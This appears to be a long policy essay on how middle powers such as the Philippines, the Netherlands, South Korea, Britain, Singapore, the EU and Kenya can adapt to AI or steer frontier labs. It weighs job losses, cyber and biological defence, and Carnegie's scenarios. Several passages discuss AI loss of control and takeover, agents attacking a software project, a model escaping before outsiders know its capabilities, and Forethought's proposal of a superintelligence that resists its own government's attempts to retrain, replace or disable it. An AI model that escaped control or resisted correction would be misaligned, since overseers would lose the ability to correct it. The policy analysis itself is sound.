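The example assumes that domestic companies keep the extra profit, which may not happen in an export industry. When an American bank replaces a Philippine call centre with AI, the bank keeps the savings. If the lost wages were again 25 billion, the Philippines would lose all of that income and 8.75 billion in tax, with no rise in domestic profits to offset either. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht describes this as a particularly dangerous outcome, in which a country loses jobs that can move abroad but doesn't get the benefits of adopting AI.

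The Philippines has a lot at stake. Its call centres and other outsourcing firms employed about 1.9 million people at the end of 2025 and earned around $40 billion that year, roughly 8% of national output. AI hasn't caused the industry to collapse so far, and employment grew during 2025 despite years of predictions that chatbots would replace it.

A study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond helps to explain this. They followed about 5,000 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. At that rate, the same amount of work needs about 13% fewer people, so employment falls unless clients send more work. But the assistant only helped people answer customers. An AI agent that handles a complaint from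 start to finish could have a much larger effect on jobs, so the industry's growth in 2025 is only mildly reassuring.

Philippine companies could run such agents themselves and charge clients for the result, using people only for difficult cases. They would keep some of the income but employ fewer workers. Leicht recommends that countries specialise in things that will stay scarce when AI is plentiful, such as factory skills in Germany or Japan, drug production in India, and healthcare or tourism. Reed calls this an imperfect fix, since the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild its own industry. It is also slow, because a 45-year-old call-centre worker can't become a nurse in a few months.

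### Singapore, Estonia and Denmark

These three countries have put most of their effort into different parts of the problem.

| Country | Main approach | Cost | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Help companies adopt AI and retrain workers in mid-career | More than S$1 billion over five years from 2024, plus S$4,000 in training credit for each citizen aged 40 or over | Share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 |
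| Estonia | Teach pupils to use AI, and build it into public services | About €3 million for the first year of the school programme, AI Leap | Share of firms using AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 14% in 2024; the school programme began only in 2025 |
| Denmark | Make it easy to change jobs, with generous benefits and retraining | Between 2% and 3% of national output a year on all labour-market programmes | Highest share of firms using AI in the EU in 2025 |

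Companies' use of AI rose by almost the same amount in Singapore and Estonia, though Singapore announced far more funding. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover companies of different sizes, but it suggests that much of the rise would have happened without subsidies, as better and cheaper tools became available everywhere.

Estonia's school programme started with about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers. It will take years to find out whether the pupils learn more or just finish their homework faster. Many pupils were already using chatbots without guidance, so training their teachers was a sensible place to start.

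Denmark's flexicurity system, which long predates modern AI, lets employers dismiss workers fairly easily. Workers with unemployment insurance can then receive up to 90% of their former pay, subject to a cap, for as long as two years while they look for work or retrain. Leicht favours this approach because it protects people without keeping them in jobs that AI can do, but admits that it won't compensate those who never find comparable work.

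Flexicurity is expensive, and it works best when there are vacancies. If AI removed jobs in many occupations at once, workers could retrain for a new occupation only to find it shrinking too. Singapore has moved a little way towards the Danish model. In April 2025 it introduced payments of up to S$6,000 over six months for people who lose their jobs, after decades of avoiding unemployment benefits.

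### What gets in the way

Weak administration is the most basic obstacle to adaptation. Estonia can add AI to its public services fairly cheaply because its agencies have exchanged data through a common system, X-Road, since 2001. A ministry with paper files has to digitise them and agree on who may see them before an AI agent can process claims. Weak administration also hampers biological defence. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many DNA suppliers in poorer countries have no duty to screen orders, often because their governments haven't yet considered the issue.

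Leaders may also fail to see what is coming. Leicht's main example is the Biden administration's January 2025 plan to sort countries into three tiers for buying AI chips, which the Trump administration later cancelled. Two European commissioners objected on the day the plan came out, and Polish ministers protested too, so Leicht's claim that it drew no meaningful public reaction from the countries it affected isn't quite right. But few governments negotiated as hard as the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy supply to win better access to chips.

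Leicht reports that visits from the heads of AI labs have made many European officials more sceptical, because the visitors have something to sell. Advice from a government's own scientists is probably more persuasive, as the British prime minister's quick response to the AI Security Institute's letter suggests.

Even a capable and well-informed government may put off adaptation because the costs come before the benefits. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings and changed how people worked. Bernardi and colleagues give smoking as another example of delay, since governments took decades to act after its harm was widely understood.

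The earlier tax example shows why a finance minister might hesitate. Suppose none of the displaced workers have equivalent work in the first year, and another fifth of them find it in each later year. Tax revenue would be lower than before for three years, and the government wouldn't make up the total shortfall until the seventh year. After a four-year term it would still be 8.5 billion behind, before paying any unemployment benefits.

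## Is adaptation enough if the gravest dangers arise where AI is built?

A government can patch its hospitals' software, monitor sewage for new diseases and retrain its workers, but none of this would help much if a company on another continent lost control of an AI system far more capable than people. Many who worry about that danger want weaker states to keep trying to steer AI development. Leicht's January 2026 essay, written for AI safety advocates (the researchers, campaigners and funders who focus on catastrophic risks), gives four reasons to stop trying to influence American and Chinese labs from outside.

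### Leicht's four reasons

Leicht thinks past attempts by outside governments to steer AI have achieved little. Leicht wrote this seven months before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over frontier models, but the Commission still hasn't ordered a lab to change a model. No outside government is publicly known to have got a lab to change its training plans. However, Leicht underrates what outside governments have achieved on safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already fixed several after hearing from British testers.

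Leicht also expects foreign rules to become harder to impose as AI gets more political attention. Each new attempt meets resistance sooner, and even a Democratic administration would be unlikely to invite Europe to keep regulating American AI companies. That seems right for rules that cost a lab money, but attention can help proposals that the superpowers already like. Trump and Xi probably wouldn't have agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents if AI were still an obscure subject.

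Attempts to steer may also do harm in the United States. American safety advocates now have to answer the charge that they want to import European rules, and Leicht thinks that campaigners who openly described treaties as a way to constrain America made every such treaty harder to get. This is potentially the most serious objection, because if it is right, steering could raise the risk it aims to reduce. But the evidence is thin. Leicht cites no vote or poll, and California passed its own frontier AI law a year after the EU did.

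Finally, steering uses up scarce credibility. Some safety advocates looked indifferent to their own countries' interests when they hesitated to support European data centres and models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. Leicht would rather they used their expertise to help those countries prepare. But the British case is evidence against the claim that steering uses up credibility. The AI Security Institute has spent three years trying to make foreign models safer, and the British prime minister acted on its warning within a day.

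In a footnote, Leicht adds that nobody has made much progress in persuading smaller governments to make extinction risk a national priority. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, gives a counterexample from the campaign group ControlAI. It had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, and 112 of them had backed its campaign for binding regulation. A politician risks little by supporting a campaign, and Britain has yet to pass such a law, but this support is some progress.

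### Which harms can one state prepare for?

Leicht also argues for adaptation directly. Criminals may use AI against rich middle powers early on, because these countries have money to steal and their governments are slow. American officials who worry about misuse might regulate the models. European officials can't, so they would have to pay for defences, which other countries could then use. Better-prepared countries would also be less likely to start wars or try to halt AI development in desperation.

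Someone who fears an AI takeover can accept all of that and still disagree, because it leaves out the harms that preparation can't reduce. In the decision model, adaptation averts almost none of the loss from those harms, so even a small chance of influence might be worth more.

| Harm | What one state can do by itself | What it can't deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Patch software, screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks early | Attacks that get through, and epidemics that start abroad |
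| Loss of access | Store open-weight models, own some hardware, practise switching | Falling behind during a long cut-off |
| Job loss | Retrain workers, support incomes, tax profits | Income that moves abroad for good |
| Concentration of power | Protect its own courts, elections and armed forces | A foreign government or company that no longer needs anyone else |
| Loss of control | Contain small incidents, disconnect vital systems | A takeover |

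States usually handle even the more manageable harms better together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers defend themselves better when they cooperate.

Concentration of power is much harder to adapt to, because it might be permanent. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* observes that authoritarian rule can end when leaders die, foreign powers intervene or citizens rebel. A regime that used AI to control the whole world might be safe from all of these. Longview, which funds work to prevent such concentration, thinks key steps towards it could plausibly happen within five years. A small country can stop its own generals from using AI to seize power, but it can't stop a similar takeover in the United States or China.

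Loss of control covers a wide range of events. The AI agents that attacked a public software project in July were out of control in a limited sense, and ordinary monitoring and quick cooperation dealt with them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), describes a more extreme case, a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. Even the American president would then be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military, and Norway's backup servers wouldn't make much difference.

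Outsiders need much more leverage to prevent a concentration of power than to help prevent a lab from losing control of its AI. A lab that loses control is among the victims, so it has its own reason to listen to a foreign tester with convincing evidence, but a warning alone won't deter a government or company that wants unchecked power.

### The time between first appearance and wide spread

A new capability usually appears first in a closed frontier model, whose maker can block dangerous requests and ban abusive customers. Some months later an open-weight model matches it, and anyone with the hardware can then use the capability without safeguards. Governments have those months to prepare. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that an open model four months behind the frontier puts defenders "on a clock", because every terrorist and hostile state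 will soon have whatever the labs have just built.

Suppose a health service needs nine months to replace vulnerable software on its scanners. If open models gain the ability to exploit that software after four months, the scanners are exposed for five. If AI progress then doubles in speed and open models remain equally far behind in ability, they catch up in two months, and the exposure grows to seven. If they instead remain four months behind, the health service gets as much warning of each new capability as before, but has to prepare for twice as many at once. Better AI can help defenders find flaws faster, but it won't do much to speed up hospital procurement.

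Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the gap between American labs and their followers may widen. American labs have more chips and can use their best models to build the next ones. They are also starting to withhold what followers would need to copy them, and Anthropic limits the use of Fable 5 for research on frontier models. So far, though, the gap has shrunk in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

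A wider gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives would reduce some harms and worsen others. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls this gap the "frontier premium" and expects the United States to restrict access most when it is large and progress is fast. Criminals would then wait longer for the newest hacking tools, but foreign hospitals might also wait longer for the newest defences, and the owners of the best models would gain power over everyone else.

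States without frontier labs may have no time to prepare for a loss of control. Labs use their newest models internally before selling them, so a model could escape before any foreign government knew what it could do.

### Christiano's warning and those who doubt it

Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, who organises the lectures, gave a similarly grim warning.

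A week later, Christiano estimated the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He thinks superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time if development doesn't slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. He was concerned partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and partly because methods of control weren't ready. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

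These figures are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal cautions that superintelligence is "not a given", that many researchers are more sceptical than the labs' leaders, and that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. The writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work, which would make adaptation even more important.

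But neither of them shows that the risk is negligible. Mallaby is discussing competition between countries, not whether anyone can control the most capable systems. His interview came out in July, before the mathematical results that worried Christiano. A government can reasonably think Christiano's estimates are several times too high and still take the danger seriously.

### What a small chance of influence is worth

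Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country of 10 million people faces a 10% risk of an AI takeover that would kill them all, and that a small diplomatic and scientific effort has a one in a thousand chance of cutting that risk to 9%. On average, the effort would save 100 of the country's own people, which makes it a good use of a few million dollars. If the true risk is 1% and success would cut it by the same proportion, the effort would save ten people on average, which is still a respectable result.

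The answer depends just as much on the chance of success, which we can't judge from the danger itself. With one chance in a million instead of one in a thousand, the effort would save a tenth of a person on average. If it were as likely to add a percentage point to the 10% risk as to remove one, it would save nobody on average. Leicht's claim about harm in America matters so much because a tiny chance of doing good can be cancelled out by a similar chance of doing harm.

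A state also needs to know what to ask for. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an equal pause in frontier development would favor China, because the United States would give up its main advantage while China could keep making better chips and putting AI to use. A fair deal would also have to cover Chinese chipmaking, which would be very hard to verify. Leicht has more sympathy for banning closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors too quickly for people to supervise, but expects Washington to resist that too, since such loops could give the United States a decisive lead.

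According to Constantin, Christiano wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which would take at least some months and possibly six to 12. Otherwise a lab that slowed down for safety could lose its secrets to a competitor that didn't. He admits that few people share this view. Still, allied security agencies could offer to help protect the algorithms, and neither the labs nor Washington would have much reason to object.

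The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recommends asking for restraints that benefit whoever adopts them, whatever their rivals do. For example, an army that lets its weapons escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first, so it has a reason to keep humans in charge. Middle powers could draft such rules in neutral language, since neither superpower would accept them from the other. This advice is sensible for weapons and crisis hotlines, but less helpful for a race between labs, where each may judge that staying ahead is worth a small extra risk of disaster.

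### Forethought's bargain

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers bargain for protection in return for their help. It fears that superintelligence could make the United States so dominant that it produced, say, 99% of the world's output. But until then the United States might need its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so they should bargain while it still needs them.

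In the first stage, they would help the United States and demand the same commercial access to frontier models that American companies have, with comparable access for their armed forces. To make this hard to refuse, they would host data centres, invest in the labs, and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches", meaning a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

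The second stage is a fallback in case the United States pulls far ahead anyway. The allies would insist that American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought argues that the United States would give up little, because it could still become as rich as it liked. For the commitment to be binding, the AI would have to keep refusing even if the American government tried to retrain it, replace it or bomb its data centres. Forethought calls this "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI" and expects it to be very hard to verify.

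The proposal has other weaknesses. A state that threatened to side with China would face the same problem the Netherlands faced over ASML, because Washington could retaliate long before superintelligence arrived. The second stage also assumes that someone can build a superintelligence that reliably keeps a promise. If Christiano is right about current methods, nobody can yet count on that. The bargain therefore addresses concentration of power but does little about loss of control. Helping one side win a race could make an accident more likely, and Forethought itself warns that alerting more governments to superintelligence might speed up its development.

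The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to bargains of this general kind because of what the weaker side gives up. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she complains that advocates of access want Europe to give "pretty much anything" for it, including cheap energy and quick permits for American data centres. In an earlier essay, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she attacks a more recent proposal by Leicht to integrate European industry with American labs, and predicts that it would deepen Europe's dependence. Hirschman's work on trade supports this worry. Forethought argues that the labs lose more by cutting off a country that uses more American AI, but that country also suffers more if they do.

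Some of Forethought's smaller requests don't have these problems. Allies could ask to see the rules that the American government's AI systems follow, and argue that military AI should obey international law. They would risk little by asking now, and they will have less influence later if the United States pulls ahead.

### Can anyone build a lever in time?

The failures of the past few years don't prove that influence is impossible. Winter-Levy points out that Taiwan would be much worse off today if it hadn't invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how valuable they would be for AI. On this view, a strong position in the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most. guywj adds that middle powers have never really tried to pool their advantages, and cites Judith Dada's suggestion that the Netherlands,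 South Korea and Japan could contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

Both proposals aim mainly at securing access to American models. A government might have enough leverage for that but not enough to change how the models are built, which would be a bigger concession from the labs.

Some funders do want to build leverage for safety. Astralis Foundation and its partner Macroscopic Ventures will fund both "building leverage" and using it to make AI safer, mostly with grants of $100,000 to $2 million. They argue that AI is more likely to be safe if more democracies shape it. Leicht advises them, which is consistent with the January essay. It left open a "door back" to influence for countries that first became strong in their own right. Leicht later told 80,000 Hours that sharing control among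 more countries would make reckless decisions less likely. Leicht admitted having no step-by-step account of how this would make superintelligence safer.

Time is the main difficulty. Taiwan needed decades to become indispensable, but the podcast High Variance suggests, in its introduction to another interview with Leicht, that middle powers may have only a few years left to act. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the $500 billion price of a joint frontier lab.

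If AI progress is slow, a country has time to build a new position in the supply chain, but it also has more time to adapt. If progress is fast, only quick measures can help. A government that takes Christiano's three years seriously can't build a company like ASML by 2029, but it could hire a dozen people within a year to test models and work on verification. They would be useful at home even if no lab listened to them.

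## Which states should adapt first, and under what conditions?

No government knows whether it has decades to prepare or only a few years. Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that two unknowns should decide a middle power's strategy. One is the speed of AI progress. The other is the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

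### Carnegie's four worlds

The two unknowns combine to give four possible worlds. Carnegie calls the one with fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. In this world, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can copy. Performance depends on enormous amounts of compute, and the labs can keep their methods secret and prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls away from China. Its security agencies then restrict the best models, and allied governments lobby for better access than the public gets. Carnegie thinks the best bet for some middle powers is a place in the supply chain, or some other form of mutual dependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

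We can tentatively place the other three worlds by their names and use the two variables to infer what a government would want to do in each.

| World | Progress | Gap | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Secure access by holding something the United States needs |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Change services and defences before competitors and attackers use the same models |
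| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate lasting terms of access while there is time |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Buy cheap models and use them well |

The size of the gap also affects what steering can achieve. If the gap is small, a safeguard in one lab's model delays misuse only until an open model catches up, perhaps a few months later. If the gap is large, the same safeguard could delay misuse for years, because attackers have nothing else as good. But Washington would also protect its labs' freedom most closely in that case, so a foreign government would be less likely to get the safeguard.

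Carnegie's grid leaves out how governments will regulate AI, which steering tries to change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a July 2026 survey about the world of 2035, covers governance as well as capabilities. The survey is useful for imagining what success would look like, but a ministry can measure Carnegie's two variables now.

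### Which world is this?

AI is progressing fast. Scores on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, for example, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Plateau, a scenario from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, hasn't happened. In that scenario, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and models still make mistakes in basic reasoning.

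The gap is harder to judge because it depends on the task.

| Measure | How far open models trail | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall index | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| British institute's hacking tests | 4–7 months | August 2026 |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British figure. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on 3 December. A lag of three to seven months is small by most standards, so late 2026 looks most like Transform or Die.

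It could turn into Chokepoint World even if open models stay the same number of months behind. Epoch AI found that they lagged by four months on average, which corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That implies the frontier advances roughly two points a month. If the leading labs doubled their speed and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would be 16 points. These figures compare only released models, so they exclude whatever the labs are using internally.

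Carnegie sees the beginnings of Chokepoint World in the restrictions of June 2026. That world could also arrive suddenly if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. A government should therefore plan mainly for fast progress and a small gap, and check at least twice a year whether the gap is growing.

### Chatham House's four routes

Chatham House takes no position on which future is likely. Its four routes depend more on what a country already has.

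A state that specialises tries to dominate one part of the supply chain. Chatham House advises such states to look for niches that suit their existing industries, invest in only one or two of them, and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers of strategic companies. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain. Britain has had a law that lets it block such purchases only since 2022.

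A state that aligns commits itself to one superpower in return for access to its technology. This suits countries that face a serious military threat or have few technical staff, but it shuts them out of the rival's technology and leaves them exposed if their patron's priorities change. The best time to ask for favours is before signing, which is when the United Arab Emirates asked. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that American leadership gives Washington only a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. If so, Washington may offer better terms now than in a few years.

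Sharing means pooling money, purchasing or rules with other states. It works best when members face the same threats, trust each other and can enforce what they agree. Chatham House thinks small groups may find this easier than the EU does, citing the example of Nordic countries building data centres together in their cool climate. It sees the main appeal of sharing as defensive, because a superpower finds it harder to isolate one member of a group.

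A state that hedges combines suppliers from several countries and builds its own capacity only where independence is essential. Japan, for example, uses American chips and cloud services but also pays for Japanese-language models. Hedging requires skilled staff to make the parts work together. Chatham House recommends it for countries without an immediate threat to their existence and names Singapore and Japan, though Japan, which relies on American troops, fits that condition less well.

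A government can use Carnegie's worlds to choose among these options. Specialising and aligning are most useful when the gap is large. Hedging works when the gap is small, because otherwise the second supplier isn't much use. Sharing takes years to arrange, so it suits slow progress. Chatham House also accepts that a state can combine these options, specialising in one field while depending on others elsewhere.

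### What pays in all four worlds

Patching and monitoring networks is useful whatever happens. If open models are close behind the best closed ones, attackers will soon have good models, and if open models are far behind, most foreign defenders may be unable to get the best ones. People who can test models are useful whether a government is choosing among many suppliers or checking the only one it can get. Software that can switch between models costs little and prevents a supplier from raising its price too far. Disease monitoring and support for people who lose their jobs would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

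Carnegie's own candidate is a chokepoint, which it considers valuable in almost every future. That seems true of owning one, since ASML, for example, would earn money in any of the four worlds. But that doesn't mean every state should try to create one. Chatham House says nobody knows which companies will be the ASMLs of the 2030s, and if one attempt in ten succeeds, an attempt is worth roughly a tenth as much as a finished chokepoint.

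Some popular proposals would help in fewer scenarios. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers pool their money and talent to build a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. As long as Chinese and American companies release such models for free, a shared model would mostly duplicate them. If the frontier pulled further ahead, the coalition would struggle to stay within two steps of it. The shared model would be a kind of expensive insurance, most useful if others stopped releasing open models before the frontier had pulled far ahead.

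### Six tests for a steering effort

Before a government tries to steer a lab, it can ask the following questions about its plan. The first three are Dylan's conditions for a usable chokepoint.

1. Does the state control something that the other side can't replace before the dispute ends?
2. Would the other side lose more than the state if supply stopped?
3. Can the state bear the likely retaliation?
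4. Will its partners hold if Washington offers them separate deals?
5. Is the demand specific, and can someone check whether the lab has met it?
6. Could the state deal with the harm at home instead, at a reasonable cost?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the state can make a request but not a threat. The fourth question matters only if the plan needs partners. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) finds that middle powers want to reshape the global order but still have to work out how to cooperate, so a government shouldn't assume the answer to the fourth question is yes.

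If the answer to the fifth question is no, the state should make neither threats nor requests, because the lab could agree and change nothing. "Make your models safer" fails this test, but "Give our testers each new model two weeks before release" passes. If the answer to the last question is yes, the state should usually adapt, though a request that takes an official one afternoon may still be worth making.

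The answer to each test will often be "probably", but the chance of passing them all can still be low. Suppose a coalition's threat has a 70% chance of passing each of the first four tests, and that the results are independent. The chance of passing all four is then only 24%. In the earlier decision model, steering was better than adapting only when its chance of success was above 29%. The true chance would be somewhat higher than 24% because the results are linked. For example, a state with a strong asset may also find it easier to keep partners.

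The answers also change over time. For example, the bargain Forethought proposes might pass the second test while the race between the United States and China is close, but not if the United States pulls far ahead.

### Six states compared

The table applies the tests to one possible steering effort by each state.

| State and effort | Irreplaceable asset? | Other side loses more? | Retaliation bearable? | Partners hold? | Specific and checkable? | Adapt instead? |
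|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: withhold ASML's machines until labs slow their training | Yes | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Hard to check | Not for loss of control |
| South Korea: withhold memory chips until labs add a safeguard against hacking | Partly | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Yes, if well drafted | Mostly, by patching |
| United Kingdom: ask to test models before release | No | No | Little to bear | Not needed | Yes | Partly, by testing released models |
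| Singapore: ask labs to fix safeguards that are weak in Asian languages | No | No | Little to bear | Not needed | Yes | Partly, with local filters |
| EU: require a safeguard against biological misuse | No, but a large market | Yes, if the safeguard is cheap | Probably | Mostly | Yes, with more inspectors | Partly, with screening and monitoring |
| Kenya: require tests in Swahili before sale | No | No | Little to bear | Uncertain | Yes | Partly, by testing released models |

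**The Netherlands** has the best asset of the six in ASML, but the talks over the company's exports showed that the country has little prospect of using it as a threat. Leicht describes limits on those exports as an appealing "desperation move" for slowing AI, though one that is probably against Dutch economic interests. The country should first reduce its dependence on American cloud services. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Dutch tax and health agencies need to know how they would keep operating in a similar dispute.

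Trading export cooperation for early test results is still worth proposing, but the Dutch should ask soon. If the MATCH Act passes, Washington will be able to compel much of the cooperation they could offer. If ASML replaced its American light source, the Netherlands could bear retaliation better and might reasonably ask for more. A Chinese EUV machine in commercial use would weaken the Dutch bargaining position.

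**South Korea** has memory factories and its own language models, and wants to build more of both. The Bennett School (2026), at Cambridge, says that strategies like South Korea's tend to treat every foreign dependence as a weakness to remove, and that total self-reliance is unachievable. South Korea's most urgent problem may be protecting its government systems and data from ordinary accidents. In September 2025, a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 government systems and destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. The government should fix this weakness before it buys many more AI chips.

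Seoul could also copy the EU's testing rules for the largest models and raise its very low maximum fine. Brookings suggests building strength for later by pooling work on AI for industry and critical infrastructure, where American platforms are less entrenched, though China is already strong in robotics. South Korea would have more reason to use its memory chips as leverage if Micron fell far behind. It would also have more reason if American troops withdrew, because Washington would have less to threaten it with.

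**The United Kingdom** should first protect its hospitals from cyberattacks, while continuing to fund its safety institute, which has obtained real changes to safeguards at low cost. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, led them to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. A health service that secures only its own computers would remain exposed to attacks on its suppliers.

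If the institute lost access to unreleased models again, and for longer, it would have good reason to move more of its testers to released and open-weight models. If labs agreed to limit their models' capabilities and wanted an outsider to check compliance, Britain should spend more on steering.

**Singapore** is already hedging by building versions of its national language model, SEA-LION, on models from Meta, Google and China's Alibaba. The Atlas Institute (2025) notes that a small population and a hot climate put Singapore at a disadvantage in hardware, and that it has concentrated on the later stages of AI instead. It still needs some hardware at home, and the best chips now require American export licences, so its first priority should be to secure enough processors for essential services.

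Singapore's multilingual testing and the talks it hosts between American and Chinese researchers are cheap enough to continue, even if they seldom change a model. They depend on both superpowers tolerating Singapore's position. If Washington enforced its draft warning against joining rival initiatives, Singapore might have to align with one side, which would make it much less useful as a host.

**The EU** is the only one of the six that can back a demand with a serious penalty. It also has a partial answer to tariffs in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets it restrict trade and investment in response to economic pressure without any single member being able to veto the decision. Its most worthwhile way to steer is to enforce its existing AI Act, which means hiring enough inspectors to check what the labs report.

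The European Union should start adapting with measures its members can't carry out well separately, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, covers protection from AI shocks and stronger public institutions, but not how to support adoption or share the gains. National governments will have to do much of that work themselves because they control most of the taxes and benefits involved.

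The outcome of the Commission's first order to change a model will help show how much the EU should attempt. If the lab applied the change worldwide, the EU would have good reason to go further. If Washington retaliated and member states quarrelled over how to share the burden, the Commission would do better to only demand information.

**Kenya** has less to bargain with than the others because the labs can evidently replace the data-labelling work it supplies. Workers in Nairobi labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama. Sama ended the work eight months early, in February 2022, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November.

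In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) finds that African developers choose models for practical reasons: affordability, access and agency. Cheap open-weight models therefore matter more to Kenya than developing frontier models. Kenya's first task is to protect the digital services that people already rely on. In July 2023, a cyberattack disrupted eCitizen, the portal for more than 5,000 government services, and some people also had trouble with M-Pesa, the mobile payment system.

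Requests to labs may be relatively good value for Kenya, because its limited public services can absorb only so much spending on adaptation. Kenya already belongs to the international network of safety institutes, where one or two specialists could contribute tests in Swahili. A common African rule would strengthen such requests, but Africa produces only about 3% of world output. Labs would probably agree to run a cheap language test for a united continent, but not to accept an expensive safeguard.
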